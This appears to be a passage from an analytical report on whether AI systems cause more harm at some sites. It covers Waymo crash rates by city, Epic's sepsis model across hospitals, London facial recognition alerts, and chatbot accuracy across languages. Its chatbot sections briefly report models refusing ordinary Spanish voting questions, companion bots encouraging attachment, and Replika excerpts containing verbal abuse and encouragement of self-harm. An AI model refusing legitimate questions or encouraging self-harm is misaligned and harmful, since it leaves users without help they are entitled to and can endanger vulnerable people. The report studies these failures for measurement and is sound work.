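The weight Z on a city's own record is close to 0 when the city has few miles and approaches 1 as miles accumulate. It also rises if cities truly differ, since other cities' records are then less informative. Jang's weights imply that a city's own record counts for half of the estimate once the city has about 56 million miles. Austin's rate appeared to be 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its weight was 0.115. The overall rate was 5.59, so the blended estimate was 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or 6.1.

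A more elaborate version draws most on data from similar cities. Jang divides seven cities into small hexagons and describes each by its roads, junctions, traffic signals, population, land use and human crash history. A neural network learns to place hexagons with similar human crash rates close together. Comparing the average positions of two cities' hexagons then gives a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. Austin scores 0.91 with Phoenix, and Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, so an estimate for Boston would draw mostly on San Francisco.

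Jang tested the approach by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Using a single rate for every city did very badly, mainly because Phoenix had far fewer crashes than that rate predicted. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but the similarity scores gave no improvement over treating the cities as interchangeable. In simulations where the scores did predict crashes, Jang needed about 12 cities to show reliably that they beat a simpler measure of similarity, so four cities may be too few to tell a useful score from a useless one.

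The forecasts for new cities are correspondingly uncertain. For Boston, the model gives a median of 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 8.3. That median is suspiciously low, because none of the four existing cities has a rate below 2.9. Jang's model also estimates a separate effect for each software version, and the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the baseline rate by about six. The forecasts seem to leave out that effect, so they may describe cars unlike nearly all of those on the road.

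### Checking the miles

Austin's apparent rate of 10.15 depends on an estimate that Waymo drove 7.29 million miles there between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang had no mileage by city for those months, so the paper divides the 116 million miles according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%. But Waymo had barely started in Austin before 2025, so this method assigns the city too few of the recent miles. In the first quarter of 2026, Austin accounted for 11% of the four cities' miles.

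Waymo's successive totals allow a better estimate. Its cars had driven 0.6 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2024, 10.7 million by the end of 2025 and 15.8 million by the end of March 2026. They therefore drove 5.1 million miles in the first quarter of 2026, and probably about 1.8 million more in April. If they covered their 2025 miles at an even pace, they drove about 5.9 million between June and December, which brings the total for June 2025 through April 2026 to 12.8 million. The true figure is likely to be higher because the service was probably growing during 2025, but it can't be much above 17 million even if all of that year's driving came after May.

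Austin's 74 crashes would then give a rate of 4.4 to 5.8 per million miles, roughly half of Jang's figure. The same even-pace calculation for all four cities gives this comparison.

| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Jang's rate | Miles from Waymo's totals (millions) | Revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 39.4 | 3.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 38.1 | 4.9 |
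| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 40.5 | 6.3 |

San Francisco now has the highest rate instead of Austin, and that rate is 1.8 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times. Much of the apparent difference between cities came from the denominator. Pooling gave some protection against this error because the formula put so little weight on Austin's own record that the city's blended estimate of 6.1 was close to the revised rate.

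All the revised rates may still be too high, because Jang's crash counts include crashes during supervised driving but the mileage excludes supervised miles. In the IIHS study, 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened during supervised driving. If Waymo does more supervised testing in some cities than in others, the error will also differ by city.

### How much does the city matter?

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies surprisingly little by city. The highest of the five rates is 1.7 times the lowest, whereas the highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest. If Waymo's cars had the same underlying injury-crash rate everywhere, chance alone would produce differences at least this large nearly one time in five. The Los Angeles rate is 1.5 times the Phoenix rate, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.2, but this is one of ten possible pairs, and an analyst who picks out a striking pair will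 sometimes find a gap produced by chance.

The cities differ much more when each is compared with its own human drivers. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 10% of the human benchmark in San Francisco and 35% in Los Angeles, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. But the human benchmark in Los Angeles is little more than a third of San Francisco's, so the higher percentage doesn't mean the cars drive worse there. The two percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because each benchmark reflects a different mix of streets.

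The types of crash Waymo has may explain why its crash rate varies so little between cities. At the benchmark rates, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. The gap was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 169 expected and 88 recorded. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and often the other driver fails to stop. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. If cities differ mainly in how dangerous their intersections are, human crash rates will vary between cities much more than Waymo's. Researchers could test this with the crash types Waymo publishes for each city.

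How often cars drive empty could also create or hide a difference between cities. About half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that, among the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those with passengers in the car caused an injury, compared with 14% of those without. As an invented example, suppose the car was empty in 60% of such crashes in one city and 30% in another. With equally good driving, the second city would have about 1.35 times as many injury crashes. Waymo doesn't publish its empty miles, so nobody outside the company can correct for this.

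Minor crashes do seem to vary by city. On the revised mileage, San Francisco has 1.8 times as many reported crashes per mile as Phoenix, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between the cities' streets still could. To find out, researchers would have to compare Waymo's crash rates on similar streets in both cities. Waymo releases its mileage by map cell and the postcodes of most crashes, but the federal form dropped the postcode between June and September 2025, so postcodes are missing for part of the period. Without that comparison, the evidence supports at most a twofold difference between these cities in minor crashes, and no clear difference in injuries.

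## Does the same AI system do worse in some hospitals and police operations?

Hundreds of American hospitals use the same AI alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and London's police use the same face-recognition settings on dozens of streets. If one product makes more errors at some sites than at others, the cause must be differences between the sites, the way each site set it up, or chance. Hospital researchers can count the cases the system missed by checking every patient's record, a method called active surveillance.

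### A sepsis alarm in nine hospitals

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which it alerts staff. Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

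Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, where the AUROC was 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap partly to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one gives fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

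A poor result at one hospital doesn't show how much the site matters. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues published results from nine hospitals, based on more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team and reported them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

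| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals, and at Hospital A it did only slightly better than random guessing. Each hospital had more than 30,000 encounters, so chance explains almost none of the variation between hospitals.

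Lyons and colleagues found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A higher sepsis rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself, because the measure always compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The more likely reason is that sepsis is hard to tell apart from very sick patients' other problems.

But Hospitals A and B account for most of the link with the sepsis rate. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only −0.2 without those two. The system also did badly at Hospital H, where the sepsis rate was middling. Nine hospitals are too few to show whether sepsis, cancer or multiple illness matters most.

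### When Covid-19 changed the patients

The mix of patients can also change within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients setting off an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many.

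Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer healthy patients, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other alerts must have come from new or sicker patients, or from a change in how the model scored patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong.

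### Does the gap between sites persist?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For each site, they picked the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The false alarm figures in the table are calculated from the study's other figures.

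| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms per 1,000 encounters | 160 | 110 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

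The new version's performance still varies between sites, but less than the original's. At these four sites, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a spread of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the new version. The new version also did better at every site, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

MetroHealth has the fewest false alarms per encounter, about a third as many as Oregon. But an alarm in Oregon is more likely to be right, because sepsis is more than three times as common there.

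The two sites with the lowest AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, are specialist referral centres. The researchers think the model performs better on sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than on sepsis that develops during their stay. This fits the larger share of emergency-department cases at Emory and MetroHealth. Differences within a hospital also support this idea. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Some of that difference may be due to patient numbers, since significance is harder to reach with fewer patients. Machine-learning models held up better across the hospital's services than fixed scoring rules did.

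Hospital routine also affects how well the system does. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers excluded these cases. Counting them as missed would have lowered the share caught from 60% at both hospitals to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

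A hospital can't simply copy another site's alarm threshold. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share and would have missed more patients at 37. Some of this difference may come from the tuning, which can change what a given score means.

The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's AUROC as much as the differences between these sites. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, one model in one health system had an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the same criteria at all four sites, which removes most of this problem. But their criteria required a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so local ordering habits could still affect who counted as a case.

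The accuracy of other Epic tools also varies by site, though some vary much less. Patel and colleagues list a study in which a score that predicts patient deterioration had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. For a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, the AUROC ranged only from 0.72 to 0.76 at three Duke hospitals. A change in patients doesn't always reduce accuracy. At Michigan, the deterioration score had an AUROC of 0.80 both for patients with Covid-19 and for those without it.

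### Device reports cluster by product

Most medical AI has far fewer published tests than Epic's sepsis model. For many products, the main public record of problems is MAUDE, a database of malfunctions, injuries and deaths reported to the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain events.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a Dario blood glucose monitor (275) accounted for 63% of the total. The four most-reported product codes, the FDA's categories for similar devices, accounted for 82%. The article also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but its table doesn't support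 that figure.

One product, the bioMérieux system, makes microbe identification the largest group in these reports, at a third of the total. Sorting the reports by specialty could therefore make AI look especially dangerous in microbiology. Without that system, the largest group would be blood glucose monitoring, with 275 of the remaining 624 reports. Radiology has most of the products, with 956 of the 1,247 devices on the FDA list that *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) used. Babic and colleagues warn that the two products with the most reports may not be worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

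Other counts show the same concentration. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 adverse events, all from 36 of the 691 devices they studied. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Counting devices with at least one report, rather than reports, would stop a single product from dominating a specialty's count. Statistical tests for clusters also need to account for repeated reports.

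Recall rates are hard to compare when a specialty has few devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 3 of 17 haematology devices (18%), compared with 30 of 692 in radiology (4%), but the 95% interval for haematology runs from about 4% to 43%. Product type was a better guide to recalls than specialty. Companies had recalled 12% of products that combined software with hardware, but 2% of software-only products.

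MAUDE can't show whether these products fail more often in some hospitals. In Babic and colleagues' sample, the event's location was blank or marked "No information" in all 943 reports. The date was missing from 298, and 610 had no entry for whether the reporter was a health professional. Location is also missing from 90% of reports on other devices. MAUDE has no denominators either, such as the number of devices in use, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates.

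Some of the coding is also misleading. Both reports coded as deaths concerned people who used the glucose monitor, but neither linked the death to the device. In other cases, the user caused the problem, for example by using expired test strips.

### Live facial recognition in London

Police records of live facial recognition show where it was used and how much. Cameras scan people walking past, and software compares their faces with photos on a watchlist. If the similarity score for a match reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

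The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments in London between 6 January and 16 October. The rates below are calculated from that list, except for the last row, which comes from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). It reports the results of a trial by the British Transport Police, a separate force for the railways.

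| Place | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlesden (3 deployments) | 17,352 | 17 | 2 | 115 | 12% |
| Wood Green (5) | 97,472 | 85 | 2 | 21 | 2.4% |
| North End, Croydon (30) | 620,911 | 421 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| Oxford Circus (4) | 151,875 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All Metropolitan Police deployments (295) | About 4.6 million | About 2,900 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
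| British Transport Police trial | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% |

The railway trial looks slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's deployments when false alerts are counted per face scanned, but far worse when they are counted as a share of all alerts, because its only alert was wrong. As with rare incidents in the news, false alerts can outnumber correct ones when almost nobody scanned is on the watchlist. The rate per face measures the risk to a passer-by, while an officer deciding how far to trust the next alert needs the share that are false.

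Harlesden's false alert rate per face was about 70 times Croydon's. The threshold was 0.64 at every deployment, so it can't explain the difference, and watchlists varied only from about 15,000 to 19,000 people. Lighting, camera position or the people walking past might explain it. But Harlesden had only two false alerts. At the average rate per face, two or more would occur there about one time in 500. The record covers dozens of places, though, so the chance that at least one would stand out this much is much higher.

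Rates for single deployments are even less reliable. Of the 295 deployments, 279 had no confirmed false alerts. Cricklewood had one among 3,500 faces, a rate 77 times the average. Crowds didn't obviously raise the rate. At a two-day event in west London over the August bank holiday weekend, the cameras scanned about 293,000 faces, and one of the 221 alerts was false. Anyone using the record should recalculate its percentages, because it lists one false alert among 12,308 faces at Uxbridge as 0.00008% instead of 0.008%.

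Results can change a lot at the same place, as they did at Oxford Circus. In early 2020, the police scanned 8,600 faces there and got eight alerts, seven of them wrong, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. In 2026, none of the 38 alerts there was a confirmed error. The location was the same, so changes in the software, its settings or the watchlist more likely explain the difference. The record doesn't count people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, so we can't tell whether fewer false alerts came with more missed matches.

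### Do false alerts fall more on some groups?

The force's yearly report for September 2024 to September 2025 records ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people came from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

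That conclusion depends on whose faces the cameras scanned. The 95% interval for eight out of ten is 44% to 97%. If black people made up half of those scanned, this imbalance could easily be chance. If their share was close to that of London's population, about 14% in the 2021 census, chance would be a very poor explanation. The cameras mostly go to crime hotspots, where the share may be higher. The 2026 record doesn't give the ethnicity of the people scanned or of those wrongly flagged, so outsiders can't settle the question with newer data.

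Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities (*New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, London Assembly, 2026). If police put more cameras in the neighbourhoods where these communities live, they would face more false alerts per resident even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

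### When an error becomes a harm

The sepsis studies measured errors, and an error doesn't always injure a patient. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics, or make staff more likely to ignore later alarms. A missed case does most damage if staff rely on the alarm and don't notice the illness themselves. The four-site study wasn't designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so the link between the system's low accuracy at Michigan and harm to patients there is an inference. Device reports have a similar limit. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which only 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm.

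Human checking probably has a large effect on what happens after a false alert. London's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the period covered by the yearly report. Officers didn't stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. By contrast, the Baltimore-area school whose detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun required no human check before police responded.

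People can also introduce errors. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis wrongly came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

How sick the patients are has the best evidence as a predictor of accuracy among the features that vary between sites, since both multi-site sepsis studies found worse results where patients were sicker. The evidence on thresholds and routines is also fairly direct, because both change how many cases a hospital catches. The evidence that human checking protects against harm comes mostly from individual events. A stronger test would compare sites that use the same system and threshold but different rules for confirming an alert.

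## Do chatbots cause more harm in some languages, countries or uses?

People use the same chatbot in dozens of countries and languages, for anything from homework to medical advice. An incident record that gives only the country can't separate the effects of language, country and use. If harmful answers were more common per user in Mexico than in the United States, the model might be worse in Spanish or less accurate about Mexican law, or people in Mexico might ask it about riskier subjects.

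Countries can have very different overall rates of harm just because people use chatbots for different things. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 2 harmful answers per 10,000 homework conversations and 20 per 10,000 health conversations in every country. If health makes up 10% of conversations in Country A and 50% in Country B, and the rest are about homework, the overall rates are 3.8 and 11 per 10,000. Country B's rate is almost three times as high, even though the chatbot is equally safe for each use in both countries.

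Testers can separate the effects of language, country and use by changing one and keeping the other two constant. For example, they can ask about the same Texas voting rule in English and in Spanish. This is a form of active surveillance, since the testers know how many questions they asked and check the answers. Like the sepsis studies, though, these tests count errors, many of which injure nobody.

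### The same voting rules in English and Spanish

In June 2026, three researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models the same questions in English and Spanish about elections in ten US states (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Of the 2,400 answers, 1,800 were to ordinary voters' questions, such as how to register or what identification to bring. Analysts compared these 1,800 with reference answers drawn mainly from official sources, and judged 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete.

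| Model | English | Spanish | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | Under 64% | Over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Country and use can't explain the gap, because both sets of questions covered the same rules in the same states. Chance is also unlikely to explain the overall difference, since its 95% interval would run from about 12 to 20 points if the answers were independent. GPT-5.5's smaller gap is less certain because each model gave only 150 answers per language.

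Missing detail accounts for most of the 16-point gap between English and Spanish. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, and the other ten points or so came from answers that were correct at their core but incomplete. The analysts classed an answer as incomplete when a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or be turned away at the polls.

The choice of model mattered more than the language. A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 got better answers than an English speaker using any of four other models. Two Spanish-speaking countries could therefore have quite different error rates because people in them use different chatbots.

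The researchers chose some states because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the percentages probably overstate errors across the United States. They also asked each question only once per model and language, although a model can answer differently when asked again.

### Where the language gap disappears or reverses

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false or disputed claims, for instance about non-citizens voting. The models rejected false claims at similar rates in English and Spanish. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* puts the same political questions to chatbots in several languages. In September 2026, it confirmed no meaningful language difference for any of seven models on two questions about US elections, one of them about non-citizen voting. Perhaps models handle famous controversies consistently because so much has been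 written about them, while a state's rules on postal ballots are harder to find in Spanish.

Chatbots sometimes answer more accurately in another language than in English. Policy Genome asked why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds without web search, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. With search on, language can also change the sources a chatbot finds. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English, although a model may not use everything its search returns.

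Chatbot performance can also vary widely within one language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. An incident record that lists only the country or language would not show this difference. On the HELM Arabic benchmark, a model developed in the region outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models that lead in English may therefore not be the best choice for other languages, and an average over many languages can hide a model's poor results in one.

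### Refusing to answer

A chatbot can also fail by not answering. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a larger test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November 2026 midterm elections. From September, the testers asked them Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the tools responded to the Spanish voting questions with a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

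Counting errors per question can mislead when a chatbot refuses more often in one language than another. Suppose 10% of the answers given were wrong in both English and Spanish (an invented figure). Out of 100 questions, an English speaker would get 8.6 wrong answers and 77.4 right ones, while a Spanish speaker would get 6.8 wrong and 61.2 right. Spanish would look safer per question, even though Spanish speakers would get less of the information they needed. Analysts should report refusals separately, since incident databases are much more likely to record a wrong answer than a missing one.

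### Safeguards in ten languages

Tests of factual accuracy don't show whether a chatbot will help with something harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of this by AI safety institutes and other government-mandated bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

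The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models from 2024 whose weights anyone can download. The English test set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. The institutes translated all or part of it into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People judged whether each response was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

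On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results. The model could again matter as much as the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

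The English advantage did not extend to privacy, where the best other language scored higher than English by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In some English responses, the model began with a warning and then gave the information. The privacy result shows that a ranking of languages can depend on which harms the test includes.

These results are more about misuse than side effects, because many of the prompts ask for help with wrongdoing. The main results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few human reviewers. Each institute judged its own languages, so stricter reviewers could make a language look less safe. Still, the institutes attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses.

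The Cantonese test shows how hard it is to separate language from country. Canada's institute translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but judged the responses by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts intended to test malicious use no longer did so under Canadian law. An answer can be acceptable in one country and not in another, even in the same language. Reviewers would have to apply one country's rules to every translation to isolate the effect of language. They could isolate the effect of country by keeping the language the same and changing the rules, for example by asking in English about tenants' rights in Kenya and in Canada.

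### Was it the chatbot or the interface?

Researchers often send questions to a model through a developer interface, which is built for software and much faster than typing into a chatbot's website. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models this way. They warn that such interfaces may lack the standing instructions, content filters and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. Voters may therefore see different answers from those in the test.

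Meta offered no comparable developer interface, so the researchers tested Muse Spark by typing their questions into its consumer chatbot. Muse Spark scored lowest in both languages, but it was the only model tested this way, so the results don't show how it would have compared with the others through the same interface.

The gap between English and Spanish is more reliable because each model received both versions through the same interface. The lack of safeguards would distort the gap only if those safeguards helped more in one language than the other.

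The interface could also have affected the chatbots' ranking in the nonprofit's larger test. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the testers used Claude without its app's safeguards, its figure would overstate the risk to people who use the app. Testers could measure the interface's effect by putting a sample of the same questions through both interfaces on the same day.

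The same problem could distort a comparison between countries. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards the company strengthened for the American elections, including ways of directing people to accurate voting information. If a company adds such safeguards to its app for one country's election but not another's, a test through the developer interface could miss the difference between the countries.

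### What people use chatbots for

The amount of risky use can change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before mid-October. On Election Day, the share was more than 5%. If Claude's error rate on these subjects stayed the same, its errors about them would have been about ten times as common per million conversations.

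How people use chatbots probably varies by place too. In the earlier sample, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. But during the midterms, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on better-known contests. So a state with many ballot measures may have more conversations in which a biased or mistaken answer could affect a vote.

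Even a large sample of conversations may contain few harmful ones. Anthropic found requests that violated its election policies in about 0.002% of conversations. If that share applies to the whole sample, about five conversations contained such requests, with a 95% interval from roughly two to twelve. These were attempts at misuse rather than side effects, but a side effect that rare would be just as difficult to compare across fifty states.

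How people phrase a question also affects how accurately chatbots answer. Stanford HAI describes KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can tell belief from knowledge. On questions about false beliefs, newer models were right 95% of the time when the belief was someone else's, but only 62.6% when it was the user's own. A chatbot might therefore do worse than a test of neutral questions indicates in uses where people bring their own mistaken ideas, such as health advice.

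People who use chatbots for company may face other risks. INTIMA, another benchmark that Stanford HAI describes, tested four models with 368 prompts of the kind a lonely or attached user might write. The models encouraged attachment, for instance by acting human, more often than they set limits on it, for instance by suggesting the user talk to a person. Zhang and colleagues found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm, in more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika that users had shared in an online community. People are more likely to share striking exchanges than dull ones, so the excerpts can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

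Incident records also suggest that how AI is used affects harm, at least for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examined 1,331 incidents and found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or deployment problems, and less often alongside defects in the model. But 86% of the records came from the OECD's monitor, so they largely reflect what reaches the news, and the coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure. Many of the incidents were also misuse, such as students making fake nude images of classmates, and provide little evidence about side effects.

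### Self-harm: from users to harmful conversations

Self-harm is one of the few subjects on which a company has published figures that outsiders can use to calculate a harm rate. In October 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often several of its models gave "desired" and "undesired" responses in difficult conversations like these.

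From these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of ChatGPT's responses to people seeking support were undesired until July 2025, falling after model changes to 20% in August and September and 8% from October to December. They applied the same percentages to every chatbot in the United States. The table shows their estimates recalculated by week. The July column is based on the assumption that the number of users grew evenly during 2025.

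| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly US chatbot users | 34 million | About 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | About 250,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | 31,000 | About 150,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, harmful conversations increased about fivefold by July 2025, then fell back to their early 2024 level even though there were seven times as many users. The yearly totals show only an increase from 2024 to 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

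They classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning use is growing while harm per use is falling or steady. Their confidence is medium because the estimate combines partial sources. When their model allows each harm estimate to be off by up to a factor of two and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5, it assigns a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 9.8% to "Escalating" (harm per use is growing) and 31.6% to "Unclassifiable".

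The number of harmful conversations is much less certain than the direction of the trend. OpenAI measured its failure rates on "challenging" conversations, so the estimates for both years are too high if its models did better in ordinary ones. An equal exaggeration in both years would not change the direction of the trend.

The assumption that other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT matters more for the trend. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If the chatbots used by the other 40% in December 2025 still failed 60% of the time, there would have been about 105,000 harmful conversations a week instead of 29,000. Harm per conversation would still have halved since January 2024, but the weekly number of harmful conversations would have more than tripled.

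ChatGPT's figures may be a particularly poor guide to companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or companion apps separately.

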